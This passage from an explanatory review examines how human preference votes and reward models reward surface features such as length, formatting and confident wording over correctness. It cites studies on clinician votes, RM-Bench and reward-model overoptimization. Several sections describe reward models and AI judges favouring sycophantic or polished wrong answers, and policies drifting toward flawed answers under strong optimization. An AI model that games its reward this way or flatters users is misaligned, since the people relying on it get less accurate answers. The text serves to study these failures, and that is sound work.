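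Surface features of the plans predicted which ones participants preferred better than which ones helped. The researchers measured the number of steps, words per step, overlap with the question's wording, variety of vocabulary and ease of reading. Adjusted for the number of features, these together explained about 12% of the variation in preferences for math plans and 14% for trivia plans. They explained none of the variation in helpfulness in math and about 5% in trivia. Participants preferred plans with fewer and shorter steps, which was a reasonable guide in trivia, where shorter plans did help, but not in math.

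This preference is the opposite of the one in PRISM and on Arena, so raters do not always want more text. The lens account is consistent with both preferences, since length may suggest knowledge to someone reading an explanation but extra work to someone about to follow instructions.

In 129 of the 300 problems, most participants picked the less helpful plan. In one problem, a basketball player scored 345 points in 15 games, with 4 free throws and 5 two-pointers in each, and participants had to work out how many three-pointers she averaged per game. One plan first calculated her total points from three-pointers over the season. The other first divided 345 by 15 to get 23 points per game, which left 23 − 4 − 10 = 9 points, or three three-pointers. Both plans lead to the correct answer, and most participants picked the season-total plan. However, only 30% of those who used it were right on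 their first try, while everyone who used the per-game plan was.

Some of the plans' flaws appeared only when the plans were used. For a question about the sport the Auckland Aces play, participants preferred a plan that needed a single search, but that search led one of them to an irrelevant page. The alternative used two narrower searches and worked every time. The researchers also examined 100 failed attempts by people and by a GPT-4o agent with especially unhelpful plans. Most failures came from carrying out a correct step badly, so checking the steps for accuracy would not have revealed the problem.

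The puzzles were short and had definite answers, and participants judged plans before trying them. Someone who had followed both plans might choose better, but the researchers could not test this because anyone who finished a puzzle with one plan would already know the answer. Preference votes on AI answers have a similar weakness when people vote on advice they have only read.

### Clinicians' votes and their own safety scores

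A doctor may immediately recognize a dangerous recommendation that a non-expert might miss even with effort. *Preferred, Not Safer* (Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 26,804 blind choices between answers to clinical questions. More than 736 clinicians from over 28 countries made these choices on a platform called MOOVE. They also scored answers from −2 to +2 on accuracy, harmlessness and other criteria. A score of −1 or lower meant that the answer could mislead or was unsafe.

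This design let the researchers compare a vote with the same clinician's assessment of the two answers, which they did for 5,168 votes with complete data, about a fifth of the total. They report how often the chosen answer scored lower than the rejected one and how often it scored no higher. Subtracting the first figure from the second gives the share of ties.

| Criterion | Chosen answer scored higher | Equal scores | Chosen answer scored lower |
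|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | 54.0% | 42.0% | 4.0% |
| Accuracy | 61.0% | 36.9% | 2.1% |

Elhassan and colleagues stress that the chosen answer did not score higher on harmlessness in 46.0% of votes, or on accuracy in 39.0%. Most of those votes were ties, in which the clinician saw no difference in safety and had to decide on other grounds. When the scores differed, clinicians chose the higher-scoring answer 93% of the time for harmlessness and 97% for accuracy. These figures are hard to reconcile with the paper's claim that preference is a poor proxy for safety.

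These results may make the clinicians' judgments look more reliable than they were, however. The same person gave the vote and the scores, and a good overall impression can raise every score. A clinician might also adjust the scores to justify a choice already made. In either case, votes and scores would agree even if both were wrong. Agreement between different clinicians would be better evidence, and it was lower for accuracy than for several broader criteria.

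The researchers also tested how well different kinds of information predict the votes. They fitted separate models to three groups of features and measured the fit of each with McFadden's pseudo-R²:

pseudo-R² = 1 − (log-likelihood of the fitted model / log-likelihood of a coin toss)

A value of 0 means the model predicts no better than a coin toss, and 1 means it predicts every vote with certainty. The last column below converts each value into the typical (geometric mean) probability that the model gave to the clinician's actual choice.

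| Features in the model | Pseudo-R² | Typical probability of the actual choice |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy and harmlessness scores | 0.551 | 73% |
| Length, clarity and completeness | 0.588 | 75% |
| Refusing or referring the case onward | 0.0002 | 50% |
| All of these | 0.731 | 83% |

Elhassan and colleagues conclude that surface features explain slightly more of the preference than safety does. But their "surface" group combines length, which is clearly a surface feature, with clinicians' ratings of clarity and completeness, which are arguably part of a good answer. A doctor who marks an answer as incomplete because it omits a dangerous drug interaction is judging its content. Since the researchers did not separate length from the two ratings, the 0.588 doesn't measure how much presentation alone influenced the votes.

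The surface group and the safety scores also overlap heavily. Their separate values add up to 1.139, far more than the 0.731 for all features together, so they must explain many of the same votes. Adding the surface group to the safety scores raises the fit by 0.18, and adding the safety scores to the surface group raises it by about 0.14. Each group therefore contains information the other lacks, but the difference between the two increases is too small to support a claim that surface outweighs safety.

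### Preferred models and unsafe models

Elhassan and colleagues base their other main argument on a comparison of two models. GPT-OSS 120B ranked first in preference, and clinicians failed it in 18.0% of their harmlessness ratings, compared with 7.2% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, which they call "a more conservative model". But Gemini ranked second, and the uncertainty ranges of the two preference scores overlap. DeepSeek-Chat ranked third and had the lowest failure rate, 5.0%, while the lowest-ranked model, GPT-4o, failed 15.7% of the time. The comparison shows that a popular model can have a high failure rate, but not that popular models generally do.

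A figure in the paper gives a correlation of −0.61 between preference and the harmlessness failure rate. For the 12 models in the main results table, the correlation between preference scores and failure rates is only about −0.06, and the rank correlation is also close to zero, so the table doesn't support a relationship in either direction. The platform covered 13 models, but the missing one would have to be extremely unusual to account for the difference. It is also unclear what the figure's negative sign means. If the figure uses preference scores, preferred models fail less often, which is the reverse of the paper's argument, but if it uses rank numbers, with 1 as the best, they fail more often.

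Because the models did not all answer the same questions, a correlation near zero does not show that votes are a poor guide to which model is safer. Each specialty chose which models to test, and only some models received image-based cases such as electrocardiograms (ECGs), recordings of the heart's electrical activity. In the ECG field, 89.9% of answers failed on accuracy or harmlessness, compared with 0.5% in endocrinology. A model could therefore have a high failure rate because it faced harder cases, while its votes came from comparisons with other models that also struggled on them. The researchers acknowledge this and caution against using their table to compare the models directly.

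Answer length raises a similar problem. Winning answers tended to be longer, and 49.6% of long answers failed on accuracy, compared with 24.1% of short ones. The models that clinicians preferred tended to be more accurate when answers were short (rank correlation 0.62), but not when they were long (0.01). Errors may be harder to spot in long answers, but difficult cases also call for longer answers, and the data don't separate the two explanations. The harmlessness failure rates in this comparison, 22.6% for short answers and 49.7% for long ones, are both higher than that of any model in the main table, so the two analyses must use different data or definitions.

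### Correcting votes with safety scores

Elhassan and colleagues built an adjusted ranking. When a clinician preferred answer A but scored answer B higher on accuracy or harmlessness, the researchers changed the vote to a win for B. They then refitted the Bradley-Terry model to the corrected votes. Several language models changed places, and the researchers report that some of the more cautious ones rose.

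The method has the advantage of using an expert's explicit safety judgment where it conflicts with the expert's overall preference. Judging by the contradiction rates, though, it would reverse at most about 6% of votes, so its effect on the models' order suggests that some were close together. A one-point difference in harmlessness can reverse a vote even if the chosen answer was far more accurate.

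The adjustment also keeps the uneven mix of cases, and it can't help when a clinician gives two answers the same failing score. One of them still gets a win, and the ranking counts it the same as a win between two safe answers. The original scores would show that both answers failed. A hospital choosing a model would find the failure rate on the kinds of cases it treats more useful than either ranking.

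### How far expertise helps

Clinicians respond to formatting even when they take their time. *MedArena* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) collected 1,571 votes from 357 clinicians, who asked their own medical questions and spent a median of 55 seconds on each pair of answers. Having one standard deviation more bold text than the other answer added about 0.63 logits, enough to beat an otherwise equal answer 65% of the time. With so few votes, the plausible range is wide, from 0.30 to 1.01 logits. Lists lowered an answer's chances. Winning answers were longer, but length had no clear effect after adjusting for formatting and the model.

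Clinicians gave a written reason for 153 of the votes. About a third of these mentioned depth and detail, and about a fifth mentioned accuracy. Some comments drew on expertise, such as one that identified a structure in a brain-tissue image and pointed out that the other answer had invented a feature. Adjusting for style hardly changed the overall ranking of models (the two versions had a correlation of 0.96), but it moved the leader to third. Wu and colleagues did not measure whether the answers were correct, and they warn that clinicians may have favored some that were persuasive but wrong.

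Which model experts prefer also depends on what they ask. GPT-4o was among the top three on MedArena and came last on MOOVE, where it failed on accuracy in more than half of its ECG ratings. Both rankings come from clinicians' votes, so expertise alone doesn't make a ranking valid for other cases.

Expertise is most useful for errors a trained reader can recognize in the text. MOOVE's clinicians rarely chose an answer they considered less accurate, while a layperson might not have noticed the difference. Care helps when the rater has a way to check, such as a calculation or a clinical guideline. Neither expertise nor care is enough when the quality of an answer depends on what happens later. Participants in the planning experiment had time, attention checks and a chance of a bonus, but they could not see which steps someone would get wrong, which the researchers learned by watching people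 use the plans.

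## How reward models learn surface features

A reward model trained on votes like these learns the voters' tastes. It can also rely on a surface feature more than the voters did, or favor one that people dislike when they see it in isolation. The training data record which answer won but not why, so the model learns whatever pattern fits the votes.

### Many rewards fit the same votes

Suppose that every pair in a dataset sets a long, correct answer against a short, wrong one, and that voters choose the long, correct answer 75% of the time. Under the Bradley-Terry model, it then needs a lead of about 1.1 logits. Let the reward be

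r = a × correctness + b × length

where correctness is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and length is 1 for a long answer and 0 for a short one. The votes require a + b = 1.1 and nothing more. A reward for correctness alone (a = 1.1, b = 0) and a reward for length alone (a = 0, b = 1.1) fit every vote equally well. But if a short, correct answer meets a long, wrong one, the first reward gives the correct answer a 75% chance of winning and the second gives it 25%.

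Another million pairs of the same kind would not help to choose between the two rewards. That requires pairs in which the correct answer is not the longer one. Real datasets contain some of these, so enough votes could separate length from correctness. But a reward model can use any pattern in the text, and some patterns will coincide with quality in almost every pair. Lamparth and colleagues conclude that a spurious feature can be indistinguishable from a relevant one.

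Length is a difficult case because thorough answers tend to be longer (Zhao, Cai and colleagues, 2025, *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*). The right weight for length may therefore not be zero, and the votes alone aren't enough to determine it.

### Why length is easier to learn than truth

People can tell that an answer is long without knowing its subject, but they need to know the subject to spot a wrong date. Singhal, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, studied how this affects training. They trained a reward model on each of three preference datasets, then generated eight answers to each prompt and measured how closely reward followed length. They also removed pairs from the data until longer answers won no more often than shorter ones, and trained new reward models on the remaining pairs.

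| Dataset | Longer answer won | Reward model's accuracy | Correlation of reward with length | Accuracy after balancing | Correlation after balancing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 55.7% | 61.5% | 0.72 | 52.6% | −0.13 |
| Stack Exchange | 59.6% | 70% | 0.55 | 61.9% | −0.09 |
| RLCD | 63.1% | 80% | 0.67 | 73.1% | 0.62 |

*Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026) describes this as reward models amplifying a mild imbalance into a strong correlation, but the imbalance and the correlation measure different things. If a reward model had learned nothing except a tiny bonus for length, the correlation between its reward and length would be 1. A high correlation can therefore mean that the model gives length too much weight, or that it has learned little else.

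The WebGPT results suggest that the second explanation matters. The reward model was only six points more accurate than the rule "pick the longer answer", and after balancing it did little better than a coin toss. (Balancing also left less data to learn from, which may account for some of the drop.)

Singhal and colleagues then tracked the gap between the reward model's scores for the winning and losing answers in each training pair over several passes through the data. For most pairs the gap stayed near zero, so the model never learned to tell the winner from the loser. When the model strongly favored one answer, that answer was usually the longer one, and nearly always so when the model was wrong. The model seems to have learned about length from a small set of easy examples and learned little from the harder ones.

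Data imbalance can't be the whole cause, since the correlation on RLCD hardly fell after balancing. These reward models are old, and some newer ones have the opposite problem with length.

### Pairs that differ in one feature

Correlations like these can't separate the effect of length from the effects of other features that come with it. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) therefore used pairs of answers that differ, as far as possible, in a single feature. It tested length, structure (such as lists), jargon, sycophancy (agreeing with or flattering the user) and vagueness (many broad claims with little detail).

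The researchers used 100 questions for each feature. The questions for length, structure and jargon came from Arena. For sycophancy, the researchers generated questions containing an opinion, such as that modern art is lazy. For vagueness, they used questions about language-processing research, which call for specific answers.

GPT-4o answered each question, rewrote its answer to increase the feature, and then rewrote that version to remove it. Bharadwaj and colleagues compared the two rewrites with each other rather than with the original answer, so that both would contain any side effects of rewriting. In one of their illustrations, one version lists the benefits of exercise for heart health, bones and mood in a sentence, and the other puts them in a numbered list.

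Four reward models, with 2 to 27 billion parameters, scored both versions. Three people also judged each pair, and the researchers took the majority choice. They then calculated two figures for each feature:

skew = share of pairs in which the version with more of the feature scores higher

miscalibration = share of pairs in which the reward model and the human majority choose different versions

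Miscalibration here is unrelated to stated confidence. A high skew isn't necessarily a fault, because people may like the feature just as much.

The results for structure show why both skew and miscalibration need to be measured. The reward models scored the structured version higher in 89.5% of pairs, the highest skew of the five features, but people preferred it about as often, and miscalibration was only about 15%.

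The skew for length is lower but is a clearer sign of a problem, because the reward models scored the verbose version higher in 60.1% of pairs, while people preferred it in only 33.7%. For jargon, the figures were 47.5% and 20.9%. The reward models also favored vague answers in about 61% of pairs, far more often than people did. Miscalibration, the rate at which the reward models disagreed with the human majority, averaged 39.4% over all five features. It was above 50% for vagueness and jargon, which is slightly worse than chance.

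The human judgments are noisy, though. Bharadwaj and colleagues report an agreement rate that counts a unanimous decision as 1 and a two-to-one decision as 2/3. Three people tossing coins would average 75% on this measure. The judges reached 72% for length and 74% for sycophancy, so the majority choice on any one of those pairs means little, and so does a reward model's disagreement with it. Skew is more reliable because it averages over the whole set of pairs. Agreement on vagueness was much higher, at 86%, but the three judges were the researchers themselves, who knew what they were testing.

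### Where the bias lies in the training data

All four reward models were trained on the same public collection of preference data, made by the Chinese company Skywork. Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 pairs of answers from it. When only one answer in a pair was structured, that answer won 65.5% of the time, compared with 54.4% when only one contained jargon.

The rise from a 65.5% win rate in the data to a skew of 89.5% does not by itself show that the reward model amplified the voters' preference for structure. A model that copied the voters perfectly would add 0.64 logits to every structured answer to reproduce the 65.5% win rate. It would therefore score the structured version higher in every pair that was otherwise equal, giving a skew of 100%. Skew measures how often a score is higher, regardless of the margin, so any consistent lean among voters, however small, can produce a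 large skew.

This doesn't justify the results for jargon, because people mostly rejected jargon when it was the only difference between answers. In ordinary data, answers with technical terms may win because they also show more expertise. The reward model then credits the jargon as well as the expertise, because the votes don't record why people chose an answer.

The training data explain the other features less well. Length, vagueness and sycophancy had about the same link to winning in the training data as in the controlled human judgments, where people leaned against verbose answers. Across all five features in the controlled pairs, having more of a feature correlated on average at −0.12 with the human choice and +0.36 with the reward models' choice. Counting which answers won in the training data therefore can't account for everything the reward models learned.

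The researchers tried to repair the reward models with more training data. They took training pairs in which neither answer had a given feature, used GPT-4o to add the feature to the losing answer, and kept the same winner. They trained the models further on 500 to 1,000 such pairs per feature, in some cases with other examples mixed in. The average gap between the reward models' skew and people's fell from 20.5 points to 10.0, and average miscalibration fell from 39.4% to 32.5%. Scores on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, hardly changed.

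Miscalibration fell by about 23 points for vagueness and 17 for jargon. The changes for the other three features were small enough to be due to chance, and two of them, for structure and sycophancy, were increases. The original reward models already favored structured answers about as much as people did, so training them to penalize structure moved them away from people's judgments.

General-purpose language models also have this problem when they act as judges. Bharadwaj and colleagues gave the same pairs to Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which chose the sycophantic version roughly 75% to 85% of the time. People chose it about 50% of the time, and the reward models chose it slightly less often than that.

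### A plain correct answer against a polished wrong one

That experiment still uses human preference as the standard. A stricter test uses pairs in which one answer is known to be wrong. In an example from *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024), a reward model scored answers about Schrödinger's cat, the thought experiment in which a cat is both alive and dead until someone looks. The model gave 4.48 to a correct answer, which said the cat illustrates quantum superposition. It gave 4.47 to the same answer with "superposition" changed to "entanglement", which is wrong, and 4.66 to a longer version of the wrong answer.

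RM-Bench contains about 1,300 prompts on general knowledge, mathematics, programming and safety. Each prompt has a correct and an incorrect answer, and in most cases GPT-4o wrote both. Liu and colleagues checked the mathematics answers against known solutions and the code with unit tests, which run a program on sample inputs. Human annotators verified the facts in the general-knowledge answers. The judgment of which answer is correct in these three areas therefore rests on an external quality signal.

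GPT-4o then produced three versions of every answer: a short one, a detailed one in plain text, and a detailed one with Markdown formatting such as headings and bold type. Pairing each version of the correct answer with each version of the wrong one gives nine comparisons per prompt. The correct answer has the more elaborate style in three of them (Easy), the styles match in three (Normal), and the wrong answer has the more elaborate style in three (Hard). A reward model that judged only content would do equally well on all three groups, while one that always chose the more elaborate style would get 100% on Easy and 0% on Hard.

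The first row of the table shows the reward model with the best average in Liu and colleagues' tests. The next two rows come from Wang and colleagues, who trained Google's Gemma 2 9B model on Skywork's 2024 data and then weighted some training pairs more heavily to reduce its bias. The last four come from *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which describes a newer family of reward models.

| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard |
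|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward, Llama 8B | 89.0% | 74.7% | 46.6% |
| Gemma 2 9B, ordinary training | 87.6% | 70.6% | 42.4% |
| Gemma 2 9B, reweighted data | 73.6% | 69.1% | 56.6% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Qwen 0.6B | 90.3% | 78.0% | 54.8% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Qwen 8B | 91.9% | 85.7% | 70.1% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Llama 8B | 97.0% | 95.0% | 86.5% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Llama 8B, extra data | 97.6% | 96.9% | 93.5% |

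The best model of 2024 did worse than random guessing on Hard. Its accuracy there was 28.4% in mathematics and 30.7% in programming, so in those subjects it usually scored a polished wrong answer above a plain correct one. Wang and colleagues' results show that ordinary training on the same company's data still produced this weakness in 2026.

Reweighting raised accuracy on Hard by 14 points but lowered it by 14 on Easy and 1.5 on Normal. The reward model depended less on style but became no better at distinguishing correct answers from incorrect ones. Wang and colleagues chose the weights using RM-Bench itself, so the gain on Hard may not fully carry over to other tests.

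The larger V2 models improved on all three groups, so they must have become better at judging content. They learned from 26 million selected preference pairs. Language models and automatic filters supplied or confirmed most of the labels, but the process began with human annotators. These annotators had to check factual claims with a search engine and have code run to see if it worked, so some of the "preferences" behind these models were external checks of correctness. The underlying language model also made a large difference. After training on the same data, Llama 8B scored 16 points higher on Hard than Qwen 8B.

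Small differences between published scores are weak evidence that one reward model is better than another. *Skywork-Reward-V2* reports an average of 64.7% on RM-Bench for one older reward model, while *Beyond Length Scaling* (2026) reports 72.4% for the same model.

RM-Bench varies only length and Markdown, so a reward model can do well on it and still depend on other surface features. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) examined five reward models, including three from the V2 family. Rewards rose or fell slightly with how typical a text was of a particular language model's writing. The correlation averaged about 0.1 but reached 0.2 to 0.4 for individual language models. Confident wording had a much larger effect.

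### Confident wording

People judge confident answers less strictly, so reward models learn from biased judgments. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had five language models write news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. The researchers used hidden instructions to ask for an authoritative tone in some cases and a cautious one in others. Crowdworkers marked factual errors, and the researchers carefully checked 300 answers themselves to estimate the true number of errors.

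Crowdworkers missed more errors in assertive answers and fewer in cautious ones. They reported more factual errors in cautious answers than in ordinary ones, although Hosking and colleagues had found fewer. The cautious answers tended to be shorter, so they made fewer claims that could be wrong. The researchers acknowledge that their own checks were not strictly unbiased.

In an earlier part of the study, the researchers sometimes showed crowdworkers an answer to a different question. This should make the answer less relevant but not less factual, yet crowdworkers also marked it as less factual. A poor overall impression seems to have affected their judgment of the facts. Assertiveness had a correlation of 0.68 with ratings of overall quality, but the researchers note that this may be because good answers seem more assertive.

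Much of this effect may be a penalty for hedging more than a reward for bold claims. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), a reward model gave an average score of 4.03 to plain statements, 0.82 to statements with an added expression of certainty, and −1.86 to those with an expression of doubt. In the preference datasets, people also disfavored expressions of doubt but did not favor added certainty. Fradkin and colleagues likewise estimated from Arena votes that tentative language lowered an answer's score and assertive language did not raise it.

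*Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (Leng, Huang and colleagues, 2024) compared identical copies of each answer to rule out differences in content. One copy had a confidence score of 7 to 10 and the other a score of 0 to 3, with an instruction that explained the scale. The reward models consistently scored the high-confidence copy higher, whether the answer had won or lost in the original data. When the winning answer had low confidence and the losing answer had high confidence, the reward models picked the loser much more often than before.

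Leng and colleagues point out that preference datasets rarely contain answers with explicit confidence scores. Human votes are therefore unlikely to have directly taught reward models to favor answers that end with a high score. The models probably learned a pattern from ordinary wording and applied it to the scores.

Fein and colleagues found that the problem persists in newer reward models. They compared direct answers ("The answer is...") with versions that began "I'm not entirely sure, but I think...". A direct correct answer should score highest, since hedging makes a correct answer less useful. It should be followed by a hedged correct answer, then a hedged wrong answer, then a direct wrong answer.

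The reward models usually scored a wrong answer higher when it was stated directly than when it was hedged. Skywork-Reward-V2 with Llama 8B, which scored 86.5% on the Hard part of RM-Bench, gave the hedged wrong answer the higher score in 2.4% of cases on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects. When the correct answer was hedged and the wrong one was not, the five models' accuracy at picking the correct answer fell by an average of 22.6 points. The drop ranged from 9.4 points for the oldest model to 30.6 for the smallest V2 model.

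The same Llama-based reward model's penalty for doubt hardly depended on whether it could identify the correct answer, though penalizing doubt might be reasonable only when it could. Fein and colleagues split questions by whether a model ranked the plain correct answer first. On MMLU, the Llama-based model scored the direct version of the correct answer above the hedged one on 99.7% of the questions where it did and 98.6% of those where it didn't.

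The exception came on PlausibleQA, a set of factual questions with believable wrong options, where a reward model from the research institute AllenAI preferred the direct version in 84.6% of the first group but only 23.5% of the second. It also scored hedged wrong answers above direct ones 62.6% of the time. A reward model can therefore learn to associate hedging with wrong answers, although this one did so much less on the other three sets of questions. The test used short answers and a single hedging phrase, so the penalty may differ in size for the longer, more varied hedges in real conversations.

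### Where reward models track correctness

Reward models are most reliable when the wrong answer clearly differs from the right one. In the first RM-Bench tests, the model with the highest average score reached 95.7% on safety, where one answer typically refuses a request and the other complies. It reached only 60.6% in mathematics and 54.5% in programming, where the error could be a single wrong step.

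Newer reward models can also detect many subtle errors. *Skywork-Reward-V2* tests its Llama 8B reward model on JudgeBench, where a model must choose the correct one of two answers. It compares the results with those of several language models, including o3-mini, an early-2025 OpenAI model that works through a problem before it answers, run at high reasoning effort. The reward model did better than o3-mini on knowledge (76.6% against 67.5%) and slightly better on mathematics (89.3% against 87.5%), but worse on reasoning (75.5% against 89.8%) and programming (78.6% against 100%). One likely reason for the lower scores is that o3-mini can trace a program step by step, while the reward model has to produce a score in one pass.

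A reward model can be accurate on one style of answer and less accurate on another. Fein and colleagues tested reward models on pairs of solutions to school math problems, one correct and one incorrect, each about 170 to 180 words long. The four newer models chose the correct solution 75% to 85% of the time. After a language model expanded the correct solutions to about 480 words, the four models chose them only 56% to 71% of the time. Developers had trained these models on data selected to remove a preference for length, and this seems to have overcorrected for length. The expansion may also have introduced some mistakes, which would justify part of the drop.

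The oldest of the five models, from 2023, did the reverse. It chose the correct solution 49.5% of the time when the lengths were similar and 83.7% when the correct solution was much longer. Someone who saw only the second figure might conclude that the model was good at mathematics.

A user's suggestion can also lead a reward model to favor a wrong answer on a question it otherwise gets right. Fein and colleagues selected questions on which each model gave the correct answer the highest score, then added a wrong answer to the prompt as the user's suggestion. The models then favored the wrong answer in 24% to 63% of cases.

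## What optimization does with a small bias in the reward

A reward model with a slight bias towards long or confident answers can still pick the better answer in most pairs. But if training optimizes a language model strongly enough for this reward, the bias can determine what kind of answer the language model gives.

### A longer answer against a more accurate one

The Arena estimates are enough for a rough calculation. For an average voter, raising an answer's accuracy score from 7 to 10 is worth 0.29 logits, and making it one standard deviation longer (roughly three times as long) is worth 0.39. Suppose a policy starts out equally likely to give three versions of an answer: the original with a score of 7, a corrected version of the same length, and a longer version that keeps the error. The optimal policy multiplies each starting probability by exp(reward/β), so the odds of the longer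 version over the corrected one become

exp((0.39 − 0.29) / β) = exp(0.10 / β)

The ratio is 2.7 to 1 when β is 0.1 and 148 to 1 when β is 0.02. The table shows the share of each version.

| Version | Reward | Start | β = 1 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, accuracy 7 | 0 | 33% | 26% | 1% | under 0.1% |
| Corrected, accuracy 10 | 0.29 | 33% | 35% | 27% | 0.7% |
| Longer, accuracy 7 | 0.39 | 33% | 39% | 72% | 99.3% |

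With a weak push (β = 1), the corrected version becomes slightly more common because the original declines. With a stronger push, the corrected version almost disappears, even though the reward for accuracy is the same in every column.

The calculation assumes that the reward model has learned the average voter's tastes exactly, in logits, and that training reaches the optimal policy. It also assumes that the effect of length is linear on the logarithmic scale and that extra length is worthless, though some of it may be useful detail. Lamparth and colleagues used a β of 0.02 to train a small Llama model against a Skywork-Reward-V2 model, so the last column is plausible, but that reward model's units may differ from the voters' logits.

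The exact odds are uncertain because a small β also magnifies errors in the estimates. Fradkin and colleagues report standard errors of 0.01 for length and 0.02 for the accuracy loss. If these errors are independent, lowering or raising the 0.10 gap by one standard error changes the odds at β = 0.02 to about 50 to 1 or 450 to 1.

The kind of prompt matters even more. On prompts one standard deviation closer to those where long, heavily formatted answers win, the correction is worth only 0.17 logits and the extra length is worth 0.55, so at β = 0.1 the policy favors the length by 45 to 1. On prompts one standard deviation in the other direction, the policy favors the correction by about 15 to 1.

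A policy that can make an answer both longer and correct will do both. A longer, fully correct answer gets a reward of 0.68 logits, and at β = 0.1 the policy favors it over the longer, flawed one by 18 to 1. The bias does the most harm when the model can easily write more but can't easily find the right answer. It also does harm when the extra text introduces mistakes. If tripling the length of a perfect answer lowers its accuracy to 7, the reward still rises by 0.10 logits, so training makes the model less accurate.

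The same reward still penalizes gross errors. Dropping from a score of 10 to 3 lowers the reward by 1.3 logits, far more than one standard deviation of extra length can offset. At β = 0.1, the policy favors a perfect answer of ordinary length over a longer one scored 3 by about 9,000 to 1. To offset the error, the bad answer would have to be about 40 times as long, well outside the range where the length estimate is reliable. Strong optimization against these votes would therefore remove answers that voters recognize as terrible while allowing small errors to spread.

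### Why more votes don't remove the bias

In a direct vote, the longer version would beat the corrected one 52.5% of the time. It has about a 69% chance of being ahead after 101 such votes and about a 94% chance after 1,001, and it is almost certain to be ahead after 10,001. Collecting more votes therefore makes the reward model more likely to rank the version with the error above the corrected one.

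Votes contain two kinds of error. Random errors, such as misreading a sentence or clicking the wrong button, cancel out as votes accumulate, and their effect on the average shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of votes. A preference for longer answers that most voters share pushes every estimate in the same direction, so it remains in the average however many votes are collected.

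Checking whether raters agree doesn't solve this either. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) points out that raters who work under the same conditions may share a bias. They would then agree with one another, and the check would pass their votes.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, proved that optimization can amplify a bias even if the reward model learned from unlimited data. Their subject is agreement with a user's false belief, but part of the result applies to any behavior an answer either has or lacks. For a weak push, and in the notation used here, the change in how often the behavior occurs is approximately

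change ≈ p × (1 − p) × (reward gap) / β

where p is how often the starting policy shows the behavior, and the reward gap is the average reward with it minus the average without it. If half of a policy's answers are long and length earns 0.39 logits, then at β = 1 the share of long answers rises by about 10 percentage points. If only 1% are long, it rises by about 0.4 points. The number of votes doesn't appear in the formula, since more votes only measure the gap more precisely.

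Shapira and colleagues also conjecture, without testing it, that the bias towards agreement is stronger when the person who wrote the prompt judges the answers, because that person may believe the mistake in it. Arena collects its votes from the people who write the prompts.

Even without a shared bias, extra votes bring slowly diminishing returns. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, used a reward model with 70 billion parameters as the standard of quality and had it label up to 300,000 pairs of answers to Arena prompts. They trained smaller reward models on these labels and measured how much the best answers improved by the large model's standard. The improvement followed

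gain ∝ √min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence the policy may use. The researchers measured M from 600 to 300,000. That 500-fold increase raises the square root of log M by only 40%. In another test they added random noise that reversed a third of the labels, and the trend was similar. Their labels had no shared bias relative to the standard, so the experiment is a favorable case for collecting more votes.

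### From helpful to harmful

A reward can also look reliable on common answers and then fail under optimization because of an answer that was rare at the start. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example with three possible answers. Two have starting probabilities of 49% each and true qualities of 0.9 and 0.6. The third has a starting probability of 2% and a true quality of 0.4, but it has a spurious feature that the reward model scores highly. The reward is 0.6 × quality + 0.4 × spurious score.

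In the table, the rare answer has a spurious score of 1 and the common ones have 0, which gives rewards of 0.54, 0.36 and 0.64.

| | Average reward | Average true quality | Share of the rare answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.45 | 0.74 | 2% |
| β = 0.1 | 0.53 | 0.82 | 9% |
| β = 0.05 | 0.56 | 0.78 | 23% |
| β = 0.02 | 0.63 | 0.47 | 86% |

Quality improves at first because the policy replaces the weaker common answer with the better one, then falls as the policy moves to the rare answer. The average reward rises throughout, so a developer who watched only that number would think the model was steadily improving. The reward would also do well in a test on the starting policy's answers, because it correctly ranks the two kinds that make up 98% of them.

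Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this pattern in language models. Collecting enough human judgments to track true quality throughout training would have been expensive, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters, from the InstructGPT project, in place of people. The gold model labeled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers trained smaller proxy reward models on most of these labels. They then optimized policies against the proxies and scored the results with both the proxy and gold models. The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell.

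One of their two methods of optimization was best-of-n sampling, in which the policy writes n answers and the reward model picks the highest-scoring one. The policy itself doesn't change, but its selected answers do. The KL divergence between the selected answers and ordinary ones is

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

which is about 0.6 for n = 4, 5.9 for n = 1,000 and 10 for n = 60,000, the largest number that Gao and colleagues tried. With d as the square root of this KL, the gold score followed

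gold score = d × (a − b × d)

where a and b depend on the proxy. The score peaks at d = a/(2b) and is back at its starting level at d = a/b, which is four times the KL of the peak. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to 60,000. Reinforcement learning gave a similar curve, with log d in place of the second d. Larger proxies, and proxies trained on more data, reached higher gold scores.

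Best-of-n uses only the order of the rewards, so a lead of 0.10 logits counts as much as a lead of 10. In the first example, where the three versions of the answer are equally likely, best-of-4 returns the longer, flawed version 80% of the time and the corrected one 19% of the time. Best-of-16 returns the flawed version 99.8% of the time.

Gao and colleagues think the fall in true quality comes mainly from answers unlike those in the training data. For example, a reward model that has learned to favor length will keep rewarding it in answers longer than any in the data, where extra length no longer helps. Random error in the proxy doesn't explain the fall. If true quality and the error are independent and normally distributed, quality still rises with the proxy on average, but more slowly, because part of the proxy's gain is error. With equal variances, quality rises half as much as the proxy.

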